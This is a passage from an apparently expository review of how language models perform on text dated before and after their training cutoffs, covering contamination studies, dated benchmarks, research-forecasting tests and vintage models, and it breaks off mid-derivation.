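In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained their own models on single years of web text to control the date of the training text completely. They started with three collections that developers use for pre-training, all of which come from Common Crawl and begin in 2013. FineWeb-Edu ends in 2025, DCLM-Baseline in 2022 and Nemotron-CC in 2024.

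Measurements made before any training showed that documents in all three collections became longer and easier to compress over the years. The mix of subjects moved steadily further from that of 2013, as did the shares of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The average embedding of a year's documents also moved, and by the last years it had shifted within one collection by about the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013.

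Some of this change comes from which pages were collected rather than from what people write. The largest yearly change in subjects came in 2017, when the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Common Crawl widened its coverage that year, adding pages within two links of sites on a list of the million most popular. Text that looked machine-written became much more common after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, but most of the trends began long before then.

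For each year of each collection, Thomas and colleagues then trained a model with 411 million parameters on about 8.2 billion tokens and tested it on text from every year. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year *t* of a model that trained on year *s*, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

Suppose the 2016 model has a loss of 3.3 nats on text from 2020, and the 2020 model has a loss of 3.2 nats on the same text. The 2016 model's excess loss is 0.1 nats. Subtracting the 2020 model's loss, $L(t,t)$, removes the effect of some years' text being harder for every model to predict.

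In all three collections, excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly with the gap between them. It grew faster when the test year came after the training year than when it came before. An obvious reason is that people keep writing about past events but could not have written in 2016 about the events of 2020.

*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) recommends testing every combination of training and test years, because periods vary so much that results from a single pair can be misleading.

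But yearly slices can't show what happens within a year. Excess loss is zero by definition when the training and test years match, and the next measurement is a year away. If a score dropped from 70 to 64 on July 1, the averages for the previous year, that year and the next would be 70, 67 and 64, which looks like a steady decline. The slices also include older pages, because they are based on crawl date. The experiment is therefore good evidence that distance in time matters over several years, but weak evidence about the weeks around a cutoff.

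Commercial models also differ from these because they train on many years of text together, usually in random order. To test how much the order matters, Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained models with 6 billion parameters on Common Crawl snapshots in chronological order. They compared these with models trained on shuffled text, using more than 7,000 questions about dated facts. The two kinds of model were about equally good at general language tasks, but the chronologically trained models had more recent and more accurately dated knowledge. The shuffled models did best on older facts, perhaps because the training text repeats those more often. In the segmented regression, a decline from older to newer facts before the cutoff would appear in *b*.

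### Scores on dated tasks

Measuring loss on web pages is very different from testing models on the tasks people use them for, so Thomas and colleagues also collected 12 datasets with dated questions. The tasks include classifying patents, matching court decisions to the cases they cite, and answering questions about the news. They tested 19 open models on these datasets, counting versions with and without a reasoning mode separately.

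OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were also tested on two of the datasets. On StreamingQA, a set of news questions, both models scored higher when the article was more recent. On SCIDOCA, which asks the model to pick which of several papers belongs at a citation mark, both scored lower when the citing paper was more recent.

The news questions cover 2007 to 2020, years before OpenAI released these models in 2026, so a cutoff can't have caused the rise. For the citation task, the question format is a possible explanation. The options include every paper that the citing paper refers to, so if bibliographies have grown longer, later questions have more wrong options and are harder for any model.

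For each of the 19 open models, Thomas and colleagues used the score from one year to predict the score in a later year. The error grew steadily as the earlier score got older. Monthly scores showed the same pattern over lags from 1 to 48 months, with no sudden jump at any lag. On average, predictions based on the previous year's score were off by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for predictions based on the average of all earlier years.

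The error grows whether scores rise or fall, so its growth is not evidence that models do worse on newer items. The lag is the time between two test dates and has no fixed relation to any model's cutoff. Even if each model's performance changed abruptly at its cutoff, pooling 19 models with different cutoffs would smooth out the change.

The same method gave a similar result where the training cutoff could not be the cause. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models, whose training data ran to August 2024, judged whether Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019 were true or fake. Each post consisted of a picture and a title. Scores rose substantially over those years, and older scores were again worse predictors of later ones.

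On social media tasks, the pre-training cutoff seems to make little difference to performance, and the age of the labelled examples used for fine-tuning matters more. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) measured how much scores improve when those examples come from the same period as the test instead of from earlier. If old pre-training text were the problem, models with pre-training text from the test period should gain less. In recognizing names, those models gained 3.5 percent on average and the others 3.8 percent. In working out which person or thing a name refers to, the gains were 2.1 and 1.9 percent. The difference was larger only in topic classification, where the models with newer pre-training text gained more, 2.0 percent against 0.6 percent.

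### Coding problems and the evidence for a step

Coding problems give better evidence of an abrupt change in performance at the training cutoff. They have clear release dates, a program can check the answers, and people post solutions online, where crawlers find them.

In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), Roberts, Thakur and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both with training cutoffs in September 2021, on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. They used 6,693 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. The later problems might have been harder, so in addition to comparing pass rates, they counted how often each problem's name occurred on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough measure of the models' exposure to the problem.

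If a model has memorized solutions, it should do better on problems that people have copied more often, even after allowing for difficulty. For problems from after the cutoff, the number of copies should make no difference, because the model has trained on none of them. Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4's pass rate rose with the number of GitHub mentions for problems from before the cutoff but not for later ones, and the difference between these two relationships was statistically significant.

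Roberts and colleagues repeated the test on Project Euler, a set of mostly difficult mathematical problems that people normally solve by writing a program. The models had to give the final number without running any code. Neither model solved any of the 72 problems from after the cutoff. GPT-4 solved some of the 765 earlier ones, which the researchers take as a sign of memorization because such answers are very hard to work out without a computer.

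This is stronger evidence than a fall in the average score, because a change in difficulty alone would not normally remove the link between GitHub mentions and success. But people have had less time to copy recent problems, so the number of mentions probably varies less after the cutoff, which would make a link harder to detect. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledge that the problems changed over time in other ways. If the explanation is memorization, the step means only that GPT-4's earlier scores were too high.

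GPT-4 dates from 2023, and evidence of this kind is harder to get for newer models. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, records the release date of each problem it adds so that users can test a model only on problems released after its cutoff. When Thomas and colleagues downloaded its public leaderboard in October 2026, it covered 28 models and 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. It therefore has no post-cutoff problems for a model with a 2026 cutoff and can't show whether the newest models have a step at their cutoffs.

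For the older models on the leaderboard, their analysis shows that scores also change for reasons other than the cutoff. After they grouped related models together, predicting a model's score from the previous month's score gave an average error of 8.2 points, compared with 18.7 points when using the score from a year earlier. When they used only months after each model's cutoff, both for the predictions and for the scores being predicted, the previous month's score still gave a 39 percent smaller error than the average of all earlier months. Scores therefore kept shifting on problems that the models could not have trained on, perhaps because the problems became harder or easier.

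Questions about news events can also produce a step, as they did for Grok-4, but for a different reason. A model will fail a question that requires a fact nobody had written down when its training data ended, even if it has memorized no test questions.

### New quiz clues about old facts

The date of a question can matter little to a model's performance, as a study of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* shows. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B, a model small enough to run on one graphics card, all 529,939 clues in a public collection from 41 seasons between 1984 and 2025. They treated clues that aired after the model's cutoff as a test of "out-of-distribution reach". They also gave 300 clues from the full collection and 300 of the later clues to Claude Opus 4.8.

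| Model | All clues or a sample of them | Clues from after Qwen2.5's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 95% |

Noever and McKee conclude that the models can transfer knowledge beyond what they memorized. This is reasonable as a claim about exposure to the clues, because Qwen2.5's accuracy barely changed on clues it had not trained on, so memorized clues can't account for most of its score.

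It is much harder to justify calling the new clues out-of-distribution. A clue that aired in 2025 may be about a river, a chemical element or a nineteenth-century novel, and a writer could have written the same clue in 1995. The new clues resemble the old ones in form and are usually about long-established facts, so they are like the held-out football reports in the earlier examples. A subset of clues about events from 2025 would be a better test of new knowledge.

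Even the two-point gap may have little to do with the cutoff. With 8,950 later clues, it is too large to be sampling noise. But Qwen2.5's accuracy was somewhat higher on the earliest seasons and had stayed between roughly 65 and 70 percent since the late 1990s. The later clues are at the bottom of that range, so comparing them with the average of all seasons mixes the earlier decline with any drop at the cutoff. For Claude Opus 4.8, the one-point difference is well within the sampling error of about 1.7 points. The later clues are also those that aired after Qwen2.5's cutoff, so Opus 4.8 may have trained on text from after many of them aired.

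### Lower scores on puzzles from before the cutoff

Conversely, scores can fall on recent items for reasons other than the cutoff. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 23,777 riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from a website where the person who posts a puzzle marks the correct answer. The paper tests nine models on a set of 255 puzzles, 56 of them posted in May or June 2026. Those 56 were post-cutoff for six of the models, which had stated cutoffs no later than April 30, 2026. The developers of the other three give a cutoff of June 2026.

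| Model | Stated cutoff before May 2026? | Puzzles from 2020 or earlier | Puzzles from May–June 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 63.6% | 56.0% | −7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 61.3% | 53.6% | −7.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 76.7% | 66.7% | −10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 29.6% | 19.6% | −10.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 63.6% | 53.5% | −10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 54.9% | 36.5% | −18.4 |
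| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 66.7% | 60.7% | −6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 49.7% | 33.9% | −15.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | No | 56.5% | 32.0% | −24.5 |

Every model in the first six rows did worse on the later puzzles, by 11 points on average, but this doesn't show that the cutoff was the cause. The three models with June 2026 cutoffs dropped by more, 15 points on average. Sharma and colleagues point out that the puzzles are not post-cutoff for these three models, so their drops can't be attributed to exposure. Another possible explanation is that the recent puzzles are harder, especially for weaker models.

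The argument is slightly weaker than it looks, because a model with a June 2026 cutoff may have trained on few of the puzzles posted that May and June. Exposure to the puzzles in training could therefore still contribute to the pattern, but the stated cutoff date does not explain it.

The samples are also small, so the difference between the two periods has a standard error of about 8 points for each model. Only the three largest drops are more than twice that. Scores do not decline steadily before the cutoff either. Six of the nine models did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier, although that middle group had only 36 puzzles.

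In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether the models had memorized old puzzles by giving them 100 puzzles that depend on a picture, without the picture. A model that had memorized a puzzle could still give the answer, so memorization should raise scores on the older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 25.5 percent of the puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 31.6 percent of those from after its cutoff. The groups had only 49 and 20 puzzles, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of memorization.

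## New research papers and other new knowledge

Most of the *Jeopardy!* clues were new texts about old facts. A research paper reports something nobody had written down before, so new research is the strongest candidate for post-cutoff text that is out-of-distribution. New claims relate to earlier text in several ways, though, and a model may still be able to explain a paper whose finding it could not have predicted.

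### Three kinds of new knowledge

Some new knowledge follows from old knowledge. Probably nobody has written down the product of two particular 40-digit numbers, but arithmetic determines it. Axioms likewise determine their theorems, even if mathematicians need three centuries to find a proof. A reasoner with unlimited time could derive such results from the old text alone. A language model has limited time, so it may assign a new theorem a low probability, but more computation could raise that probability without newer data.

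Other new knowledge combines known parts in a new way. The method paper might apply a technique from image recognition to language models. Researchers could form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three from 1,000 known techniques, far more than they could ever test. Any particular combination is therefore improbable in advance, as is any particular football report. But earlier papers also contained new combinations, so having one is typical of a research paper.

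Earlier text does not settle contingent facts, such as who wins an election or what an instrument will measure. At best it gives the odds. Suppose the polls before Eastmere's election justified chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent for three candidates. The average surprisal of the winner's name is then at least

$$0.5\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.5} + 0.3\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.3} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2} \approx 1.49 \text{ bits,}$$

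and no amount of computation can lower it. Yet the result isn't atypical, since even the weakest candidate had one chance in five. A fact can be impossible to know in advance and still be an ordinary draw from the old distribution. Other contingent facts are far more surprising. When physicists discovered a kind of radiation that nobody had suspected, even the wording of the report may have been atypical.

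Most papers contain more than one kind of new knowledge. In the method paper, the definition combines known parts, and any proof follows from the definition. The benchmark scores are harder to classify. In principle they follow from the definition, the data and the random seed, which people could already write down, but in practice someone has to run the experiment. A model has to guess the scores unless it can run code.

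### New points and the convex hull

There is also a geometric way to ask whether an input is new. Represent each input as a point with one coordinate per measurement (for an image, one per pixel), and check whether a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points. The convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The hull of three points on a sheet of paper is the triangle they form. A model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it.

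Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new points with more than about 100 coordinates almost never fall inside the hull. A simple calculation shows why. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so every coordinate of a point in the hull must lie between the smallest and largest training values. With 1,000 training points, a new value is equally likely to take any of 1,001 places in the ranking, and it falls outside the old range with probability 2/1,001. If the *d* coordinates are independent, the probability that all of them stay within range is

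$$\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{1001}\right)^d.$$

The probability of landing in the box that these ranges define is 99.8 percent for one coordinate, 13.5 percent for 1,000 coordinates, and about 1 in 22,000 for 5,000. The hull is smaller than the box, so the probability of landing in the hull is lower.

In high dimensions, adding training data hardly helps to bring new points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a *d*-dimensional ball. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are at least around $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and a 148-digit number for 1,000. The researchers also found test images outside the hull in standard image collections, both in pixels and in a trained network's features.

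If this result were used as a test of novelty, nearly every input would count as new. The calculation assumes that the new point comes from the same distribution as the old ones, so it applies equally to a football report from before the cutoff that was held out of training. Converting text to embeddings doesn't avoid the problem, because embeddings often have thousands of coordinates. An input inside the hull isn't necessarily typical, either. The average of two training photographs is always inside, but it looks like a double exposure. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that interpolation, defined this way, is a poor indicator of how well a model will do on new data.

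### Reading a new paper

A more practical approach is to consider whether the model is reading a future paper, judging its contents, predicting its findings from earlier work, or producing those findings itself. These tasks differ greatly in how much information they need that is found only in the paper.

A model given the whole paper only has to follow the text and apply any new definition to the user's case, so it doesn't need to have known the findings already. Later papers don't seem unusually hard to predict as text, since all 14 models in the compression study by Li, Guo and colleagues compressed arXiv papers from 2023 slightly better than earlier ones.

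Predicting the words is easier than getting the content right, and two projects give rough rates of content errors. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, had a language model summarize the ideas in papers from public machine-learning leaderboards, then checked the summaries in their test set against the papers. About 4 percent were incomplete and about 8 percent contained errors, ranging from a wrong output dimension to an invented component. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, used language models to extract causal findings from economics papers, such as the effect of a higher minimum wage on employment. Three economics professors checked 206 of the findings and approved 83.5 percent.

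Most of these papers are probably older than the models that read them, so the error rates are a baseline. To attribute errors to a paper's date, someone would have to show that models make more errors on newer papers.

### Judging which results matter

Mathematicians usually state their most important results in the introduction of a paper. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tried to predict which results they would put there. One predictor was a weighted sum of measurable properties, such as the lengths of the statement and its proof. The other was Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024, which rated the significance of each statement.

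To see whether standards had changed, Gangloff fitted the weights on papers from 2010 to 2018 and applied them to 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of every language model in the experiment. The old weights had an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.590 for weights fitted on the recent papers. Both figures come from the same recent papers, so a difference in test sets can't explain why they are so close. What mathematicians emphasize seems to have changed very little, at least in the respects these properties measure.

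But an AUC of 0.59 means that the properties only weakly predict authors' choices. The old weights keep nearly all of that weak predictive power, and a better predictor might detect changes that this one misses.

Both predictors did better on the recent papers than on the old ones. The score for Qwen2.5's ratings rose from 0.674 to 0.702, and the score for the weighted properties from 0.526 to 0.590. The recent papers were complete, but the old ones came from a collection that omits any part of a paper kept in a separate file, so many of their proofs were incomplete. Gangloff attributes the improvement to this difference. The result is still evidence against memorization, since a model that relied on having seen the old papers should have done worse on the new ones.

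Even a test of forecasting can contain little new knowledge. In another experiment, Gangloff predicted which theorems volunteers would add to lists of notable results in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Qwen2.5's ratings had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.89 for additions made up to two and a half years after a chosen date. However, most of the additions were classical results, such as Roth's theorem from the 1950s, so the knowledge was old even though the listing was new, as with the quiz clues.

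New definitions are harder to judge than new theorems. Mathlib's contributors mark the main theorems and definitions in each file, and Gangloff tested how well different kinds of information predict those marks.

| AUC for predicting which items contributors mark as "main" | Theorems | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Properties available when someone writes the item | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| How much later results use the item | 0.58 | 0.68 |
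| Qwen2.5-32B's rating | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Later use is the best of the three predictors for definitions, where the language model does little better than chance, but for theorems it adds nothing to what was already visible. This matters for the method paper because its least familiar passage is a definition. The definition's value depends on what other researchers do with it, which nobody knows on the day the paper appears. A model could therefore judge that value poorly because it lacks this information, as human readers do, even if the text is not out-of-distribution for it.

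### Predicting what a study will find

Forecasting results is a stricter test of whether earlier text contains the answer. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced BrainBench, an influential early attempt. Each question pairs the abstract of a 2023 neuroscience paper with a copy that reports altered results. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's answer. The models averaged 81 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent for 171 human experts.

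Those models are now old, and they had a lot of help with the task. An abstract's opening and closing sentences contain clues to the findings, and the models did much worse when they saw only the passages with the results. Still, many findings in new papers were evidently at least partly predictable from the earlier literature.

#### Economic effects

Lee and colleagues tested 19 newer models on economics. Each model gets the setting and result of one study (a positive, negative, mixed or insignificant effect) and predicts which of these four results a related study found in a different setting. The main test has 415 pairs of studies. A second test has 101 pairs in which the study to be predicted appeared after August 2025.

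The table compares several models' scores. The last column comes from a separate experiment on 68 older papers, in which each model tried to name the title, an author and the journal from a description of the setting and the variables.

| Model | Main pairs | Newer pairs | Change in points | Older papers identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 82.2% | −8.4 | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3% | 84.2% | +4.9 | 26.5% |
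| GPT-5.2 | 76.9% | 69.3% | −7.6 | 7.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.4% | 55.5% | −20.9 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 77.8% | 86.1% | +8.3 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.8% | 50.5% | −16.3 | 0% |
| Mean of all 19 models | 74.8% | 72.2% | −2.6 | 14.6% |

The average drop is small, and sampling error could easily account for it. With only 101 newer pairs, the standard error of the change is about 5 points for one model, and averaging over models reduces that error only partly because they all answer the same questions. Lee and colleagues also warn that the two sets differ in composition, since the newer pairs can include studies that never appeared in the leading journals the main set comes from.

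Exposure doesn't explain the pattern well either. Gemini 3.1 Pro could identify most of the older papers and lost 8 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 could identify hardly any and lost the most. Lee and colleagues found no consistent link across the models between identifying a paper and predicting its result correctly. But this does not rule out exposure, because a model can learn a finding without being able to name its source.

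Accuracy differed much more between findings that agreed with the related study and findings that didn't. Given only the setting of the study to be predicted, models were right on 83.3 percent of the pairs that agreed and 55.8 percent of those that disagreed. Adding the related result raised the first figure to 87.7 percent and lowered the second to 44.3 percent. Copying the related result would have scored 70.1 percent on the main set, only a few points below the models' average. The models also correctly predicted only about 19 percent of insignificant effects, compared with 78 percent of positive ones.

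A new study can be easy or hard for a model to predict regardless of when it appeared. Earlier papers help the model predict a result that repeats an established pattern, but they can lead it to a wrong prediction when an unusual setting reverses the effect.

#### Which method will win

Mule and colleagues asked models to predict which of two machine-learning ideas would score higher on a benchmark. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea whichever idea was shown first, so random guessing would score 25 percent. After fine-tuning on about 10,600 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 77.1 percent, while GPT-5, without fine-tuning, scored 61.1 percent.

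The researchers divided the ideas from each period between the training and test sets, so these scores are not evidence about performance on future ideas. They also built a newer test of 705 pairs, using papers from 2024 onwards, on which the fine-tuned model fell to 45.7 percent and GPT-5 to 46.0 percent. These large drops may not be due to time alone, because three other changes could each have made the task harder. The newer test covers additional fields, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules. A different model wrote the descriptions of the ideas. The researchers no longer selected pairs by the size of the difference in scores, so near ties could enter the test.

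The fine-tuned models may also have learned to favor newer ideas, since newer methods usually beat older ones. On the pairs with the largest differences, most of these models did better when the newer idea won. One version's explanations even called an idea "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. Part of what looks like judgment about research may therefore be an ability to tell how recent it is, which the word-count classifiers also had.

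### Anticipating topics and ideas

In the economics test, the research question was already chosen. Forecasting what researchers will work on requires predicting the question too, and scores depend heavily on how precise the forecast has to be.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the recent machine-learning literature on one of 52 topics up to a monthly cutoff and asked for five research ideas. Another model then checked for matches among papers from roughly the next four months. Repeating this for twelve cutoffs gave 624 forecasts. When GPT-4.1 read recent abstracts directly, at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper in 49 percent of cases. When it first condensed the recent papers into a paragraph, the figure rose to 76 percent. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 95 percent with the same approach.

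It would be surprising if the small model, Qwen2.5, were really so much better at predicting the future of the field. Li and colleagues had a sample of forecasts assessed without reference to later papers, and Qwen2.5's were broader. Broad forecasts are much more likely to find a match, because each forecast was compared with an average of 313 later papers. An idea general enough to fit one paper in a hundred has about a 96 percent chance of fitting at least one of 313. Qwen2.5 often kept its lead under a stricter matching rule, so breadth may not explain everything. The models may also have trained on some of the later papers, since the benchmark restricts what they read during the test but not what was in their training data.

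In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on proposals reconstructed from papers at 2024 machine-learning conferences, then scored new proposals by their similarity to papers from 2025. The score of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 63.0 to 69.7. Graduate students compared 60 of its proposals with proposals based on published papers. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 cases and the paper-based proposal in 25, with 10 ties.

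However, the model received a research question derived from one of the 2025 papers. Before fine-tuning, it scored 62.6 with the question alone, but only 51.3 with the earlier papers and no question. Much of its apparent foresight therefore came from the question, which specified the problem to solve. A paper from a 2025 conference may also have circulated as a preprint in 2024, so the conference year only approximates when its findings became available.

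#### Comparing models with a research community

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models for whole research proposals without giving them a hint. They froze the literature of four research areas at the end of 2025. Six models searched it and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from January to August 2026. As a human baseline, they measured how closely each 2026 paper resembled the others.

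On average, the models reached about 26 percent of the human level in matching the literature the papers cited, and 18 percent in matching their ideas. The models often proposed similar problems for similar reasons, but much less often proposed the same concrete approach or research plan. This fits how quickly possible combinations multiply, since many researchers can recognize an important problem, but each has a huge choice of ways to attack it.

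The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A researcher writing in June 2026 could respond to a system released that March, while the proposals drew on a library that ended in December. Papers from the same months may resemble each other partly because their authors knew about the same recent events. But training on newer text did not close the gap. Two of the models that finished training before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models that might have seen some of the papers. In machine-learning systems, the best result was 6.0 percent for Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, and 2.3 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026. The human level was 13.6 percent.

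These scores don't establish that the 2026 papers are out-of-distribution. The papers matched one another in only a small share of their ideas, so even a model that knew their distribution exactly would score low. Similarly, someone who knew exactly how often a coin lands heads would almost never predict a sequence of 100 tosses. The models scored below the human level, which shows that their proposals have a different distribution from the papers, but a model that writes differently from researchers can still read their work without difficulty.

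Experts who didn't know the source of each text gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly weaker directions. Some might still have been good ideas that nobody had pursued.

### Producing new findings

A result that nobody had before is the most direct evidence that a model can go beyond its training text. Gangloff cites two recent examples from mathematics. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with a counterexample that mathematicians have since checked. Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, largely on its own, writing out a known proof in a form a computer can verify.

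The counterexample is new knowledge, since no training document contained it, but it follows from mathematics that was already accepted. It shows that a model can reach a result that is absent from its training data. As Gangloff points out, people had already fixed the goal and the concepts in both cases, so neither example shows that models can work out which new concepts are worth having.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) cites a harder test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The test is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory combined existing physics with existing geometry and explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. But the old text couldn't have included the measurements of starlight during the 1919 eclipse that later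 supported the theory, so a model might propose it without being able to tell whether it was true.

Testing this requires a vintage model, trained only on text from before a chosen historical date, as Lüshi-1840 was. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to behave as if the year were 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge.

#### A model trained on text from before 1931

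Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They measured its surprisal on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from a *New York Times* feature, grouped by decade. Surprisal rose after the cutoff, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, so the change looks gradual rather than like a sudden jump at 1931.

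Some of that shape may come from later text that slipped into the training data, such as misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed from 1933 onwards. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks about the 1930s and 1940s would lower surprisal for those decades and could make the rise appear later than it should. Unlike Liu's ratio for Lüshi-1840, the measurement also has no reference model to correct for how hard each decade's descriptions are to predict.

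A later study, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), found a rise closer to the cutoff. It tested TypewriterLM and other historical models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Each model's surprisal starts to rise shortly before or after its own cutoff and stays higher afterwards. Because the rise moves with the cutoff, harder descriptions of later events can't fully explain it. According to the paper, the measure can't rule out leaked text, and a modern model helped select the events, which favours those still famous today.

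Text written before a model's training cutoff can also be out-of-distribution, although a rule based only on dates would count it as in-distribution. In *Chronologic* (2026), talkie is the best model at assigning high probability to authentic answers from historical texts. Models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than random guessing when the answers are long, because they assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern style than to a right one in period style.

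#### Python for a model that predates computers

Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years after talkie's cutoff. They gave each model a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then a problem from HumanEval, a standard programming test. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. For comparison, they trained modern models of the same design on web text, which includes code.

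The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either simple one-line answers, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example. In the best-known case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by copying the code and changing a plus sign to a minus.

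Programming is about as far outside the training distribution as written text can be. The model could use the unfamiliar notation because it was in the prompt, but it could do little beyond what the examples showed. A newer model reading the method paper is in a far better position because most of the paper's notation and concepts were already common in its training data.

On standard tests, talkie scored lower than a modern model of the same design trained with the same amount of computation, but the nine-decade difference in the date of their training text explains only part of the gap. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved it, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects account for the rest. In one experiment, training on the raw output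 of older scanning software was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts.

Nobody has yet answered Hassabis's question this way. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying, but report no results. Leaks would matter more in these tests than in the surprisal measurements, because a single modern footnote could reveal the discovery.

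### Familiar questions with new answers

Detectors that score the wording have nothing to flag in the question about Eastmere's mayor, because only the answer has changed.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations indicate that a fact has changed since its training cutoff. They wrote 3,511 dated questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies. They put these to six models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024 and recorded each model's activations as it began to answer. Then they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the activations whether the fact had changed.

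The probe's AUC was 0.83 to 0.95 on facts it had not been trained on. Methods based on the model's uncertainty or on internal signs of truthfulness scored 0.49 to 0.57, close to chance. A model can therefore be just as confident about an outdated name as about a current one.

A probe could also score well just by detecting the year in the question, because a question about 2026 is more likely to involve a changed fact than one about 2015. To control for this, the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the AUC by 0.07 on average. The figures above include this correction.

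In the most informative experiment, two models received exactly the same questions, one model trained before a fact changed and the other trained after. Across twelve pairs of models, the probe's score was higher for the earlier model in 97.5 to 99.8 percent of comparisons. A detector that sees only the question must give the same verdict for both models, so it will be wrong about one of them. Whether an answer is out of date depends on both the question and the model's training data.

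Elbadry and colleagues interpret the probe as detecting that a fact has changed since training, but it can't literally do that, because training leaves no trace of later events. The probe may instead detect signs that a fact is likely to change, such as a type of job with high turnover or a coach who had already held the post for a long time. That would still help in deciding when to search for a current source, and Elbadry and colleagues report that using the probe this way keeps accuracy about the same with fewer searches. But the probe can't supply a new mayor's name, and it could miss a change that nothing in the training text made likely.

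## Whether gradual change rules out a sharp boundary

Eastmere can replace its mayor overnight, but large bodies of text change slowly. Excess loss grew smoothly with distance in time in the yearly models that Thomas and colleagues trained, and the surprisal that Liu measured for Lüshi-1840 climbed over several decades. Results like these suggest a general argument against the date rule:

1. Text drifts gradually, so one month's text is close to the next month's.
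2. A model responds similarly to similar inputs.
3. Therefore the model's average performance changes gradually from month to month.
4. Therefore no date separates in-distribution text from out-of-distribution text.

Statement 3 follows mathematically from 1 and 2, given suitable definitions of "close" and "similarly". The step from 3 to 4 needs a separate argument because it is about where a word applies.

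### The bound behind the argument

Let *P* be the distribution of items in one month and *Q* the distribution in a later month, where an item is a text together with its right answer, if the task has one. Let *f* be the model's loss on an item, and let $E_P f$ be the average loss over *P*. Then

$$|E_P f - E_Q f| \le K \cdot W(P, Q).$$

*K* is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which limits how fast the loss can change from one item to another. It is the smallest number for which

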